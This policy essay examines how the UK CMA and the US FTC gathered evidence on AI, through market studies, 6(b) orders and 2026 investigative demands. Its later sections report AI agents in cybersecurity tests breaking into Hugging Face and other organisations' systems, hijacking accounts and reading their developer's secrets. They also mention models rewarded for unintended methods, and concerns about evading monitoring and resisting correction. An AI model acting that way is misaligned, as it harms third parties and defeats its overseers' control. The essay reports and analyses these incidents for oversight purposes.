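The CMA built its analysis around 16 open questions, such as whether models would keep getting larger and whether consumers could recognise false information. For each, it described how things might turn out well or badly. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary, the CMA said its uncertainties about developers could make it harder for some firms to compete. It did not show that this was likely.

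The CMA acknowledged this limit in a footnote, where it called the outcomes "stylised" and did not claim that any of them would happen. It thought the future was too unpredictable for a complete and accurate list, but that it could still usefully extend current trends to see where they might lead. It had heard mixed views on whether the markets for AI products would become concentrated, and had not reached a view of its own.

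A list of plausible developments is a reasonable start for deciding what to watch, and limiting it to likely ones would have been a mistake. The CMA would need much more before ordering a company to change its business, but it was not proposing to intervene. For example, it heard that models could help developers write the code for better models, and it mentioned recursive self-improvement among some "speculative views". Anthropic's 2026 securities filing about AI-driven acceleration suggests that this was the right subject to watch. However, the CMA published no figures on how much of developers' research AI was already doing, so nobody could use its report as a baseline.

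### The 2024 update

After publishing its first report, the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders for feedback, held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, and spoke to about 20 more stakeholders in early 2024. It published an update paper on 11 April and the longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) on 16 April. According to a Stanford University count, developers around the world had released more than 120 foundation models in the seven months since the first report.

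The CMA also revised its principles for the industry. Bird & Bird's *Guiding the development of AI* lists the seven it proposed in September 2023: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. The final list in Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* has six. Flexibility, the freedom to switch between models or use several, overlaps with choice and no longer has its own heading. The CMA kept transparency and accountability, the two principles closest to safety. Transparency means giving consumers and businesses the right information about a model's risks and limitations, and accountability means that developers and deployers are responsible for what their models produce. The principles were not legally binding, but existing competition and consumer law already required some of the same things.

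The CMA now named three risks to competition:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as chips or data, might restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
- Companies that are already powerful in other markets might use that position to distort customers' choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between major players might reinforce or extend the power they already have.

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that the authority had been curious when it began the work and now had "real concerns". Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again* questioned the sterner tone, since the arrival of so many new models seemed to show that competition was working very well. The CMA answered that a few large technology companies were present at almost every level of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to the apps that people use. It also worried that hospitals, banks and the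 armed forces would be less resilient if they came to depend on a handful of suppliers. A fault in one widely used model could then affect all of them at once, which is a safety problem as well as a competition problem.

### What followed

The concern about partnerships led the CMA to open five formal merger inquiries, in which it can compel evidence. It closed all five without imposing a remedy. In May 2024 it found that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral did not give Microsoft enough influence to count as a merger. In September it decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, did count as a merger but was unlikely to harm competition substantially. The same month it dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small for the deal to qualify. In November it found that Google did not have material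 influence over Anthropic.

The inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took the longest. The CMA invited comments in December 2023 and closed the case in March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to examine. In four of the five cases, the CMA ended its inquiry after finding that it had no jurisdiction, and none of the five inquiries was about whether the models were safe.

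The CMA still monitors AI markets, focusing on consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth, and may publish further updates. Concerns about computing power also informed its separate market investigation of cloud services.

### Studies in other countries

Several other competition authorities have studied generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content.

| Authority | Report | How it gathered evidence | Notable outcome |
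|---|---|---|---|
| France: Autorité de la concurrence | June 2024 | Public consultation from February 2024 | Recommendations on computing power, data and minority investments by large technology companies |
| South Korea: Fair Trade Commission | December 2024 | Written survey of about 50 companies | A policy report on competition from chips to finished services |
| Japan: Fair Trade Commission | June 2025 | Discussion paper in October 2024, public comments, interviews | A "version 1.0" report, open to later revision |
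| India: Competition Commission | October 2025 | Research by a management institute, including a survey and interviews | Guidance for companies on auditing their own AI systems for compliance with competition law |

These authorities raised largely the same concerns as the CMA about chips, cloud computing, data, skilled staff and partnerships. The Indian study came closest to examining the behaviour of AI systems themselves, because it considered whether pricing algorithms might collude without human agreement. Its suggestion that companies audit their own systems could be adapted to safety, though self-audits that nobody checks would add little to what developers already do.

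The Japanese authority plans to revise its report, which suits a fast-moving industry better than publishing a single final document. The French authority has also returned to the subject, opening an inquiry into chatbots in January 2026. Coordination would also help, since the same few developers matter in every country. Five authorities would probably learn more by dividing up the subject and asking more detailed questions than by each sending those developers a general questionnaire.

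### What voluntary answers can establish

Consultation works best when the people who know something gain by revealing it. A start-up that cannot get chips wants to tell the authority, as does a publisher whose work was used to train a model without payment. This is why the CMA learned so much about access to computing power and data. But few people outside a developer know about its failed safety tests or near misses, and those inside usually have little to gain by reporting them to a competition authority.

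The CMA also had trouble settling disagreements. Some evidence suggested that user feedback was of limited value for improving models, because staff had to review it by hand. One company with a large user base reported that it had not yet seen diminishing returns. The CMA published both accounts and left the matter open. With compulsory powers, it could have required each developer to disclose how much its models improved when trained on more feedback.

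The CMA faced a similar problem over safety. Journalists had reported that early versions of Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved manipulatively towards users. The CMA repeated the allegation, noted that it had not verified the reports, and listed the limits that Microsoft had since placed on conversations. Microsoft was the obvious source of records of what had happened. In its 2024 update, the CMA likewise relied on developers for capability comparisons, writing that Google "claimed" its Gemini Ultra model beat GPT-4 on several tests and that Anthropic claimed the same for Claude 3.

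Much of what the CMA reported about safety testing is anonymous. One developer filtered personal data out of its training material, for example, and another trained its models to refuse requests that could lead to crime. Anonymity encourages candour, but readers cannot tell which developers take a given precaution. Compelling developers to provide evidence would at least let the CMA's own staff compare them, but it would not by itself solve the problem for readers, because confidentiality rules would still apply to what the CMA published.

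The absence of complaints is the hardest consultation evidence to interpret. The CMA recorded that no stakeholder had raised concerns about non-compete clauses or restrictions on what employees could publish. Eight months later, in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Such agreements differ from the clauses that the CMA mentioned, but they can keep safety concerns from reaching the public, and the people asked to sign them were the ones best placed to complain. The CMA could have found these terms without a complaint if it had been able to require every developer to hand over its standard exit agreement, and had thought to do so.

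## Compulsory written orders: the FTC's two studies of AI companies

The FTC has twice used 6(b) orders to make AI companies answer its questions, whereas the CMA learned about foundation models from what companies chose to tell it. In January 2024 the FTC began a study of partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it began a study of companion chatbots, asking companies how they test their products for harm. The chatbot study is probably the closest any competition authority has come to a general inquiry into AI safety, but the FTC has not yet published a report on it.

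### The partnerships study

By late 2023, journalists had reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were investing billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the two developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services in return. The companies' announcements left out most of the terms. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that these gaps motivated the study.

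The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to five companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders concerned three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Press reports suggested these were the largest of their kind. With only five recipients, the FTC also stayed well below the ten-person threshold for clearance.

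Staff expected the partnerships to change quickly, so they limited the order to five specifications. Each company had to provide:

1. The agreements themselves, including side letters, and every strategic reason for the deal that the company had considered.
2. Evidence of its influence over its partner and its part in the partner's decisions about products, prices, access and staff, with the subjects and dates of regular meetings and any board seats or oversight rights.
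3. Every analysis written for senior management of the deal's effects on competition, on other companies and on its own plans.
4. Senior management documents since the start of 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, restrictions on the partner, and competition in cloud computing and generative AI.
5. Everything it had given to any other government, American or foreign, in inquiries into the same subjects.

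Staff called these specifications narrow. They cover few partnerships, but the fourth has six parts and extends to competition in any cloud or generative AI product. The fifth took the least work to answer, because each company had already assembled the material for someone else. It also let the FTC see what the companies had told the CMA and the European Commission, which were looking into some of the same deals.

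The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) set a 45-day deadline, but the companies kept supplying information until September 2024, about eight months after the orders went out. Staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

### What the orders added to the public record

The business press had already reported that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. It had also reported that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and that the cloud companies received part of the developers' revenue. Internal documents confirmed to FTC staff that several partnerships shared revenue. They also showed that some of the companies had recognised that a cloud company might buy its partner outright, and that others were less keen on a purchase.

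On control, the public knew that Microsoft had held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The orders revealed that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. This could affect safety because a developer that wanted to try a new model on a small group of its own customers might have to negotiate with its partner.

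The developers' promises to buy cloud services were public too, at least in outline. Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google, and OpenAI had committed "billions" to Microsoft. Internal documents suggested that several respondents saw these commitments as linked to the cloud companies' investments, although at least one cloud company had publicly claimed that the two were separate and that different teams had handled them. One cloud company listed a large commitment to its cloud service first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. One cloud company also noted that it ran little risk in building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

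These documents are the best evidence in the study that compulsion works, because a company is unlikely to volunteer documents that cast doubt on what it has told the public. But staff kept the respondents anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the company that made the public claim was among those whose documents cast doubt on it.

The study also shows that leaving out a question can make a finding inconclusive. Staff learned that some developers' discounts on computing were much larger than certain advertised ones, such as the discount of about 56% that Google offered on some AI hardware to customers who committed for three years. But cloud companies also negotiate private discounts with other large customers, and the FTC had not asked about those. Staff therefore could not say whether the partners got special treatment, which one more question to the three cloud companies might have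 settled.

#### Technical information

The findings with the most bearing on frontier AI concern technical knowledge. Some of this was public: Amazon and Anthropic had announced that they were designing chips together, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. The confidential documents gave a fuller picture of what passed between partners:

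- Cloud companies could see the specifications of cutting-edge models, and the methods that developers used to build, test and deploy them.
- In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams. A respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
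- At least one cloud company received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.

In one document, a cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

These findings matter to anyone worried about the theft of a frontier model, because they show that sensitive knowledge about such models was spread over more companies, and more staff, than the companies' published statements made clear. But the FTC was studying competition and did not ask how the partners protected this knowledge, or whether the cloud companies could access the model weights. It already had the right companies under a compulsory order on a closely related subject, so a single specification on security would have added little to the burden of responding.

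#### Areas to watch

At the end of the report, staff named three possible effects on the wider market. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled staff, developers might find it hard to leave their partners, and the cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products.

The evidence for these concerns varies in strength. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power. According to another document, steep discounts for a few large customers were encouraging "hoarding behavior". As evidence that switching is difficult, staff used public records to show that OpenAI was still moving its code to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies became partners. This evidence shows that computing power was scarce and that switching is slow,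 but not that any partnership had made matters worse for other developers.

In a post published with the report, staff listed six questions for later work, including how cloud companies share information among their investment, AI and cloud teams. The answer would help to show whether the third concern is realistic, because a cloud company cannot easily copy its partner's secrets if it keeps them from its own AI researchers.

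### Redactions, caveats and a partial dissent

Almost every dollar figure in the FTC report, including those in both summary tables, comes from press articles or company statements. When staff relied on confidential documents, they usually referred to "at least one" partnership or respondent. They blacked out names and numbers, and sometimes most of a sentence. Many footnotes contain only the words "Respondent Document Submission" followed by a black bar.

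The FTC had promised to aggregate or anonymise confidential information where necessary, but aggregation hides little when a study covers only three partnerships between five companies. Staff therefore described the kinds of terms they had found and left out the amounts. Readers can learn that some contract in the study contains a given clause, but not whether Anthropic's agreement with Amazon does. Staff acknowledged that confidentiality limited what they could publish about each partnership.

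They also acknowledged that they had not carried out a formal legal or economic assessment, and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. To judge the effects on competition, they would have needed evidence from other companies in the market, such as rival developers and smaller cloud providers. They warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. The information was also ageing by the time they published it, because the companies' answers stopped in September 2024. That November, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, doubling the amount it had invested.

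Two of the five commissioners objected to part of the report. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman later that month, wrote the main objection, which Melissa Holyoak joined. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), he supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand the partnerships, and he thought the company documents added valuable insights. But he dissented from the section on areas to watch, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future and that the FTC should not publish speculation. He advised readers to skip the section or "read it with tremendous skepticism".

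Ferguson worried more broadly that the FTC might regulate AI too early and stifle it or drive it abroad. He also wanted the agency to stop large technology companies from controlling the AI start-ups that might challenge them. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, likewise valued the more detailed picture of the partnerships. She suggested that future work might examine whether contracts between technology companies restrict what their users can say.

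Ferguson was right that the evidence could not show how the partnerships would affect competition, and staff had said so themselves. It is less clear whether staff should have left the section out. Authorities conduct general inquiries partly to learn where problems might arise, and staff labelled their concerns as things to watch. If the FTC published only what it had established, it could say very little about risks that have yet to cause harm, including the gravest risks of frontier AI.

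The disagreement suggests how to design a safety study that can survive a change of leadership. Ferguson and Holyoak, both Republicans, accepted the factual account that staff had prepared under a Democratic chair and objected only to the predictions. A developer's test results and security arrangements are similar facts, so an authority could publish as much of this information as it can and put its forecasts in a separate document.

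The report's caveats also limit its use as the basis for an enforcement case, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in its commentary, *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case based on the study.

### The companion chatbot study

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders went to six corporate groups. The commissioners again voted 3–0, this time with Ferguson as chairman. The FTC said it wanted to know what steps, if any, the companies had taken to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, and to protect children and teenagers.

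Reports of serious harm prompted the study. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025 and cites a lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role. It also cites press reports of chatbots holding sexual conversations with children. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) mentions reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users. Holyoak had urged the FTC for months to open such a study.

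The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 specifications, several of them with ten or more parts. It defines a companion product as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering emotional support, advice, education or entertainment. This definition covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as chatbots that play a fictional girlfriend.

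Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to reply, which would put the deadline near the end of October 2025. Within 14 days of receiving it, the company had to tell the FTC which questions it could not fully answer from its own records, and who held the missing information. A company official had to swear to the answers. If the company withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to list the document and give its grounds. The FTC also invited companies to discuss narrowing any question that was broader than necessary.

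### How the FTC asked about testing for harm

Four of the specifications follow a product from development to use by the public.

| Stage | What the company must describe and document |
|---|---|
| Building and testing (specification 11) | How it trained, tested and red-teamed the product and any underlying model it developed; which safeguards it considered, and why it left any out |
| Assessing harm before release (12) | Which harms it looked for and how it chose them; its metrics and thresholds; who did the work and with what qualifications; the job title of whoever approved release |
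| Monitoring after release (13) | How it finds harm, for example through automated filters, human reviewers or complaints |
| Responding to harm (14) | Which safeguards it considered or tested after release, what the tests showed, and which safeguards it adopted, rejected or removed |

These are much better questions than a general request to describe the company's approach to safety. Specification 12 applies to the first version of a product and to every update that materially changes its features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability. A full answer would therefore let staff compare versions and see whether a company had loosened a threshold or dropped a test to release a product sooner. The question about rejected safeguards is also valuable, because companies seldom publicise the precautions they considered and decided against.

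Other specifications would help the FTC check these answers. Each company must hand over documents about concerns that its employees or contractors raised, along with its analysis of those concerns. These documents could include internal warnings that a consultation would miss. The company must also report how many of its employees work on trust and safety, AI ethics, testing, and keeping users engaged, so FTC staff can see how it divides its effort.

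The FTC also requires companies to report the median number of minutes people spend with a chatbot each day, and the figures for the heaviest users, by month and age group. Companies must also report monthly revenue by age group and describe any link they have drawn between revenue and engagement. FTC staff could use this information to examine whether a company had a financial reason to keep the most vulnerable users talking.

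The FTC's choice of age groups limits what such data can show. It asked for several groups under the age of 25 but only one for everyone aged 25 or over. In February 2026, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote to the agency about the dangers of chatbots for older people. They described the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real person. The FTC's usage data will not distinguish someone of his age from a 30-year-old, though his case could appear among the complaints and individual incidents that the companies must report.

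An order this thorough also takes a long time to answer. Companies must describe every output they have linked to a harm, including its date, the user's age group and what they did about it. They must also produce all complaints received since January 2022 on a long list of subjects, with identifying details removed. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, this could mean an enormous number of records, and the FTC will probably have to accept samples of some of them.

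### How far the order reaches into frontier AI risk

Four of the companies, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop their own large models. The FTC is compelling them to explain how they test for harm, although it does not suspect any of them of a particular offence. Meador wrote that the FTC needed to find out whether and why "frontier AI models" were behaving as alleged, and quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on how poorly anyone understands their inner workings. No earlier market inquiry appears to have asked frontier developers such detailed questions about their safety testing.

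The order's wording could even cover some of the gravest risks. It defines a negative impact as any actual or potential adverse effect, not only on the user, that relates to a chatbot's outputs, use, design or software. Helping someone make a biological weapon would be a potential adverse effect of a chatbot's outputs. Specification 11 also requires a company that developed the underlying model to explain how it tested and red-teamed the model. On a literal reading of the order, OpenAI's answer about ChatGPT should include its tests for dangerous knowledge of biology.

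The FTC may not receive such material. None of the 23 specifications mentions severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The FTC introduced the study as an inquiry into companion chatbots, with particular attention to children, and the authorising resolution mentions advertising, safety and data handling. A company's lawyers would have a reasonable case for leaving out material about weapons, and the agency's staff might well agree, given how much they already have to read.

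The FTC also did not ask about loss of control, including whether models evade monitoring, resist correction or behave differently when they detect a test. It did not ask how much of their own research companies have handed to AI, how much computing power they used for training, or how they protect their model weights. These questions are about developers, whereas the order is organised around consumer products.

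The same focus limits what the FTC can learn about unreleased models. The order covers companion products that a company is developing or plans to deploy in the United States, as well as tests that the company carried out before release. But it does not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, however capable, because that is not a companion product. The study also leaves out Anthropic, one of the leading developers, which received no order.

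These omissions suit the study's purpose, and adding every frontier risk would have made an unwieldy order worse. But the way the FTC framed its questions about testing carries over to those risks. It could ask about a model's ability to find software flaws in much the same terms: which tests the company ran, what result it would have considered unacceptable, what it found, and who then decided to go ahead.

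### The state of the chatbot study in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nearly fifteen months after the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or interim findings, or announced any enforcement case based on the study. In the latest detailed account, a June interview with the regulatory news service MLex (2026), Ferguson said that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that he expected to publish "sometime next year", meaning 2027. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* covered in October 2026, are separate from this study.

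If Ferguson keeps to that schedule, the report will appear between 16 and 28 months after the orders. That would be quick for a 6(b) study, which he told MLex usually takes about five years. He said the FTC chose few companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed. Even so, the companies were evidently still sending material eight or nine months after receiving orders with a 45-day deadline.

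Others have acted without waiting for the evidence. According to MLex, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots by June 2026, and at least seven had passed rules on how chatbots deal with minors. Families had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI. Ferguson still hopes the report will be useful to Congress and state legislators, who he thinks have had to rely on anecdotes and a few prominent incidents. It may help states that have yet to legislate, and help the others correct their laws.

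### The two studies by the four questions

Compulsion clearly helped in the partnerships study, where it let staff read contracts and internal papers that no company had published. It should matter even more in the chatbot study, because failed safety tests can embarrass a company more than the terms of a cloud contract. But the FTC can only compel a company to report what it knows, so if a company never tested its chatbot on conversations about self-harm, the order does not make it run the test. The FTC would at least have the company's sworn admission that it had not, which could be among the most useful answers in the study.

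Neither study was fast enough to inform a decision about releasing a particular model. The partnerships study, with five specifications and five respondents, took a year, and the chatbot study will take longer because its order is much longer. The delay matters somewhat less than the time to publication suggests, because FTC staff can use the answers as soon as they arrive. The chatbot order also covers events up to the date a company fully complies, so a company that answers late should have to include its newer products. Neither feature helps people outside the FTC until it publishes something.

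The chatbot order is far stronger on technical facts. In the partnerships study, the FTC learned that companies exchanged information about models, but it did not ask how those models performed in safety tests. In the chatbot study, it asked for the metrics, thresholds and results. Staff will see what the company measured, but they will have no access to the model to repeat the tests. They will also need enough expertise to recognise a weak test. The Office of Technology wrote the partnerships report, but the Bureau of Consumer Protection leads the chatbot study, so the FTC would benefit from involving its technologists closely.

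The FTC cannot impose a remedy through either study. The partnerships study gave the agency and the public a better description of the deals, and the chatbot study may lead to new laws or enforcement. Meador wrote that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later, targeted investigations found violations. Ferguson expects the answers to show what consumers believe about chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether companies' claims about their products are false.

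Ferguson also told MLex that he did not want to learn about the market through enforcement. That is sensible for an unfamiliar industry and could spare companies some misdirected lawsuits. The danger is that the FTC uses the study as a reason to delay enforcement. Section 6(b) does not prevent it from opening a case during a study, and if the answers reveal that a chatbot is seriously harming children, the FTC should act without waiting for the report.

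## Investigation after incidents: the FTC's 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Ferguson hoped to avoid learning about AI through enforcement. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the public knew that models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

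### The incidents and when they came to light

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and normally run without the safeguards of released products. The tests should therefore have no connection to real systems.

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a security breach. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Constantin's *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents took part in the breach.

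OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which Sabin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. An internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. After the alert, staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) added that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May.

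Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and urged other developers to run similar reviews. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside partner on the tests, had left the connection open. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations did not know anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them.

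The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, but missed some. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no other case as serious.

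| Incident | When the company noticed something wrong | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents probe Hugging Face, May 2026 | Related warning signs in late May | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Related alert on 27 June | Mid-July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Between 23 and 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
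| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters another organisation's systems, January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

OpenAI underestimated the warnings it had, while Anthropic did not know that the evidence was in its files. An official inquiry would have to ask different questions to uncover each failure.

The four rows may not cover every incident. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that in late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents. Most of these may prove trivial. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found only the same four incidents.

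### From confirmation to formal demands

Accounts differ on when the FTC's investigation began. A spokesperson said it opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told the New York Post on 30 September that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago". Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began before the OpenAI incident, which would mean July at the latest.

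Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* may reconcile the differing accounts. According to the article, Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, and the attack on Hugging Face made them more urgent. If the FTC did open a formal investigation before 21 July, it had suspicions that it has not explained and took at least twelve weeks to send a demand.

The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

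This description comes from one unnamed source, but other evidence supports it. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer protection violations. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, described its demand in an investor filing. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, lists the demand's subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

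The FTC plans to send demands to third parties later, and officials have named METR as one recipient. METR is more likely to be a witness than a target, though some press reports list it among the companies under investigation, because it sells no product to consumers and both developers have had it independently investigate their incidents. A civil investigative demand can go to any legal entity that may hold relevant material, so METR's nonprofit status would give it less protection than it might against a 6(b) order.

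Questioning METR could reduce its access to developers' internal records. Developers share these voluntarily, and they will share less if they expect METR's notes to be used in an enforcement case. The FTC could limit this loss of access by getting the records from the developers first and asking METR only for what the developers cannot supply.

Little news of the investigation has emerged since October. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint or settlement, and there is no public sign that any executive has testified or that METR has received its demand.

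### How the investigation differs from a 6(b) study

In this investigation, unlike in the chatbot study, the FTC is asking whether the companies broke the FTC Act, and the suspected breach limits what it can ask. If a developer challenged a demand, a court would consider whether the material was relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The court would easily accept a question about what OpenAI told customers about its security, but it might reject one about how much of its research OpenAI has handed over to AI.

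The FTC therefore needs a theory of how the companies wronged consumers. One possibility is deception, a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This would explain the FTC's interest in marketing and privacy policies, because its staff can compare a company's public assurances with its incident records. But the theory fits the incidents less well than it fits products on sale, because OpenAI identified an internal research model as the main driver of the intrusion at Hugging Face, and no customer had bought that model.

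The other possibility is unfairness, which depends on injury that consumers could not avoid. The FTC has used this power against companies that failed to protect their customers' data. Here the agents broke into someone else's systems, so the FTC would have to extend the theory. Its best evidence may be the hijacked Hugging Face accounts, since their owners could have done little to prevent the hijacking. The case against Anthropic looks weaker on the public facts because the company's filing mentions a model that viewed one person's personal data.

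Some of the most worrying facts fit neither theory well. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, they may not have injured any consumer, but for anyone concerned about loss of control, the break-in may be the most important part of the episode. Another such fact is OpenAI's finding, which Sabin also describes, that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. An enforcement lawyer might treat these facts as background, while a general inquiry could make them its main subject.

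Companies also answer differently when they might be sued. OpenAI had particular reason for caution by October. In August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face breach, and on 29 September a public interest law group had sued it over the same breach. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI had published its admission about missed signals before these lawsuits, and its lawyers might well object to such an admission now. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of possible "disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views. If Anthropic believes that warning, it has a further reason to answer narrowly.

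The power to take testimony partly makes up for this. Lawyers can polish the written answers to a 6(b) order for weeks, but an executive under oath faces follow-up questions. FTC staff could ask who decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, what that person knew, and whether anyone senior heard about it.

Secrecy is a larger drawback. The FTC published the text of its 6(b) orders, so outsiders could see what it had asked and point out omissions. It has confirmed the 2026 demands but declined to discuss them further, and the answers may stay confidential unless it brings a case. Anthropic's investors have learned more from the filing the company made to sell shares than the public has from the FTC. The filing revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against the theft of model weights. A general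 inquiry into frontier AI would want this kind of information.

Unlike a 6(b) study, enforcement can also end in a lawsuit or a binding settlement if the FTC finds a breach. The FTC's data security settlements have often required years of assessments by outside experts, and a similar settlement here could require regular checks of how a developer isolates its tests. But it would bind only the company that signed it, and the FTC would first have to show a plausible breach.

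### Whether an inquiry in 2025 could have found the facts sooner

A single 6(b) order about testing in 2025 would almost certainly have uncovered none of these break-ins. If the FTC had sent one to frontier developers that September, alongside its chatbot orders and with the same 45-day deadline, the answers would have been due around the end of October. The earliest incident with a known date happened in January 2026. Anthropic did not date the other three in its summary, but one involved Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than the one in the January incident.

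An inquiry before the incidents could have uncovered some of the weaknesses behind them. The FTC could have asked how each developer checked that its test environments had no internet access, who reviewed the records, and who had authority to stop a test. If it had put the first question to both Anthropic and Irregular, their answers might have shown that each was relying on the other. The FTC had already questioned the companies on both sides of each deal in its partnerships study. However, the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular may have arisen only after they had answered.

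Repeated reports would have had a better chance. Section 6(b) allows annual as well as special reports, so the FTC could have asked for regular updates. The dates below assume quarterly reports due 30 days after the quarter ends, or monthly reports due 15 days after the month ends.

| Request | Answers due | What they could have contained | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
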